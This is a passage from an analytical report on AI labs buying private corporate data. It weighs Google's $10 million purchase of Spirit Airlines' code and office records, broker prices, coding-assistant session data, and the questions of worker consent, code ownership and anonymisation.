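The largest publicly reported sale was of internal data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the data in a bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million, against $7.5 million from Mercor. A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). A contractor has to remove personal information before Google receives the data.

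Court filings from August list what Spirit was selling, and PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for $10 million* (2026) describes them in detail. The software part includes:

- 516 repositories with about 30 million lines of code
- 43,170 pull requests with their descriptions and review threads
- 372,585 commits with the full history
- issue trackers, automated test results and logs from the software that runs the tests

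There were also 667,563 IT tickets, 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams records. In principle, Google could reconstruct many cases like the login problem.

Google could probably mine only a modest number of tasks from the pull requests, though. SWE-bench turned about one pull request in 40 into a task, and Microsoft AI about one in 384. At those rates, Spirit's code would yield about 110 to 1,100 tasks. Most purpose-built tasks cost $200 to $2,000, so a lab could buy that many for $22,000 to $2.2 million. Google could get more tasks from the repositories by inserting bugs or having agents write new ones, and a company's pull requests may convert at a different rate from public ones. Even so, the code alone seems unlikely to explain a price of $10 million.

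Google seems to have wanted the office records at least as much as the code. *Why Google Bid $10 Million for a Failed Airline’s Data* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the deal as a sign that AI companies want to automate white-collar work in general. A Google spokesperson said only that the data could help improve "our products and AI models", according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*. The sale is good evidence that a leading lab will pay for private work records, but weaker evidence of how much it will pay for private code.

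### Offers and brokers' claims

Google has also approached programmers directly. In June 2026, 404 Media published an email inviting some Android developers to join a confidential pilot, in *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI*. Google offered to pay for the code of their current apps, archived projects and prototypes. Developers would keep their rights and could sell the same code elsewhere. The email gave no price, and 404 Media's source was a developer who had received the offer, so the story doesn't establish that Google bought anything this way.

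According to the email, Google would use the code for purposes including "developing coding evals and benchmarks", so at least some of the demand for private code is for testing models. But an app becomes less useful as a test if its developer sells it to several labs, because one lab may train on code that another is using to compare models.

The startup Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot. Eight days later, Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its Slack messages, GitHub records, project plans, files and meeting transcripts, according to 科创板日报. Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, refused this and several similar approaches. The offer shows that Mercor was willing to discuss that price, although the final payment could have been much lower.

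Brokers quote larger sums. *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes pitches, reviewed by WIRED, that offered companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files. One email raised the possibility of $2 million. The pitches also cited more than $45 billion in lab spending on private data. That is hard to believe as a yearly figure, since OpenAI reportedly planned to reach $8 billion a year in spending on environments and human experts only by 2030.

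One broker, Pangea.ai, publishes its rates in *Get Paid to License Your Code*. It offers companies $100 per million tokens of source code and $40 per million tokens of git history, the record of past changes. It claims to have licensed 11,069 repositories and to have earned their owners $6 million in 60 days. These repositories contain 11.8 billion tokens of code and 45.3 billion of history, so licensing each one once at the listed rates would earn about $3 million. The licences are non-exclusive, and the claim could still be true if buyers licensed each repository about twice on average.

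These rates don't fit the other known prices well. At roughly ten tokens per line, Spirit's 30 million lines of code would earn $30,000 per licence, or 0.3% of what Google agreed to pay for the whole archive. A startup with Pangea.ai's usual mix of code and history would need about 10 million lines of code to earn Miskell's $25,000. Exclusive rights might explain part of the difference. MIT Technology Review found that pricing was still uncertain.

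The best sign of growth comes from Protege, which helps companies judge whether they can sell their internal data. By August 2026, it had handled at least $100 million in data deals that year, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 科创板日报. The total covers many kinds of data, so code could be a small part of it.

### Sessions with coding tools

Companies that run coding assistants also have private records of how people use them. A session can include a vague request, the model's changes, the user's complaints, and the version the user kept. Public pull requests rarely contain that back-and-forth, and the requests in sessions are closer to what users will ask of the next model.

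Some companies give users a reason to share these records. Meta released a coding agent in August 2026 that costs much less if users let the company train its models on their work, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026). The discount is effectively a payment for data, but it won't appear in figures for labs' data spending. It probably attracts hobbyists and small firms more than companies with valuable code to protect, so the shared work may include relatively little from large private codebases.

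In March 2026, GitHub changed its terms so that it could train on individual users' interactions with its assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. It also stated, as quoted by SmarterArticles, "We do not use private repository content at rest to train AI models." The phrase "at rest" limits that promise to stored code, so it seems to allow training on passages of private code that Copilot reads or writes while someone is using it.

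A recorded session is easier to use for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, which requires a grader and a copy of the repository as it was when the session began, so that a model can try the same job again. Whether the user kept the code is a weak substitute for tests, because people sometimes accept code without reading it carefully. Sessions may be more valuable as a guide to what users want and where models fail, which a lab can use to decide what tasks to build or buy.

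### Employees' consent and customers' data

Workers usually have no say in whether their employer sells the messages they wrote, and they get little of the proceeds. MIT Technology Review reported that the money typically goes to senior creditors and investors. Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told the magazine that employers should get workers' express consent, but that no federal law bans such sales.

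After the union for Spirit's flight attendants objected, Google agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identification documents, and to let an independent assessor review the processed data. The union then withdrew its objection. Most workers in the United States have no union, but a bill in Washington state would prohibit employers from selling even de-identified records of their workers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. The bill would make a sale of workers' messages like Spirit's illegal in that state.

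Customers never agreed to have their data used for training either. Spirit's data sale to Google excluded customer profiles, loyalty accounts and recordings of support calls. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman said the two companies had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*.

SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its model Grok, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin points out that in Europe, a company that never had the right to sell data doesn't gain that right by going out of business.

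### Who owns a company's code

A company generally owns what its employees write at work, but its repositories may also contain code from contractors, customers and other software firms. Springshot, a software company, objected to Spirit's data sale to Google on the grounds that some of the data might be Springshot's intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*.

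The August sale agreement would have left the buyer with most of this risk. Spirit promised that it owned the assets, but the promise would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer had to accept the data "as is" and give up any complaint about infringement. Brokers handle the problem mostly by relying on the seller. Pangea.ai tells companies to submit only code they hold the rights to. This assumes that companies know which code that is, but the founder of a failed startup may no longer be able to ask the people who wrote it. The lawyer Greg Ewing called data of this kind "legally radioactive" in the MIT Technology Review story.

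### The limits of anonymisation

If a contractor replaces an engineer's name with the same label, such as "Person 17", in every ticket, chat message and commit, the records still fit together and a lab can build a task from them. But anyone who remembers that the engineer worked on a particular login bug can identify Person 17 and read everything else that person wrote in the archive. Using a different label in each system makes the engineer harder to identify, but the lab can no longer match that person's tickets, messages and commits to one another.

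Spirit's August agreement required the contractor to preserve the links while removing personal data, and the revised November terms still aimed to preserve them, according to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. In October, 121 members of Congress had warned that removing names and email addresses doesn't necessarily make a dataset anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

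The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell says Google itself has made a similar argument. By his account, when competition authorities told Google to share search data with rivals, it objected that truly anonymising the data was nearly impossible.

In its reply in the Spirit case, Google relies on rules as well as on scrubbing the data. It promised not to try to identify anyone, and the independent assessor must review the remaining risk before the contractor can certify the data. These rules improve on the August terms, which were written mainly with consumers in mind. They protect less against theft or leaks, because they don't bind people who get the data that way.

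A lab that wants only coding tasks could avoid much of this risk by discarding the messages and keeping the code, tests and a rewritten ticket. It would lose the messages it could use to simulate colleagues, and much of the record of failed attempts, which partly distinguishes private data from a public pull request.

### Do models learn more from private data?

Landymore doubts that models can learn much from companies that failed. This objection is strongest for data that a model imitates directly, such as emails about strategy or sales. It is weaker for coding tasks, because a startup can fail for lack of customers even if its programmers fix bugs well, and the grader checks the fix whether or not the company made money. However, a small startup in a hurry may have written few tests, and its pull requests are hard to turn into tasks without them.

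Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells labs a simulated business for agents to practise in, told Forbes that labs need the "noise" of real workplaces to test models accurately. That is plausible for testing, since users' requests are noisy too, but noisy data may not be better for training, where a vague prompt or an unfair test can penalise correct work.

MIT Technology Review noted that no company had published tests comparing training on this data with the alternatives. The closest published evidence is the MicroCoder experiment on public contest problems, where much of the gain over an older set probably came from using newer problems. Material a model hasn't seen before may therefore be worth paying for, but new public code and newly written tasks can also supply it.

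To compare private and public tasks fairly, researchers would have to match them for difficulty, length and test quality, train a copy of the same model on each set, and test both copies on code from a company that supplied neither set. Labs that spend millions on private archives may well have run such experiments. They have little reason to publish the results, because a result favoring private data would raise the price of the next archive.
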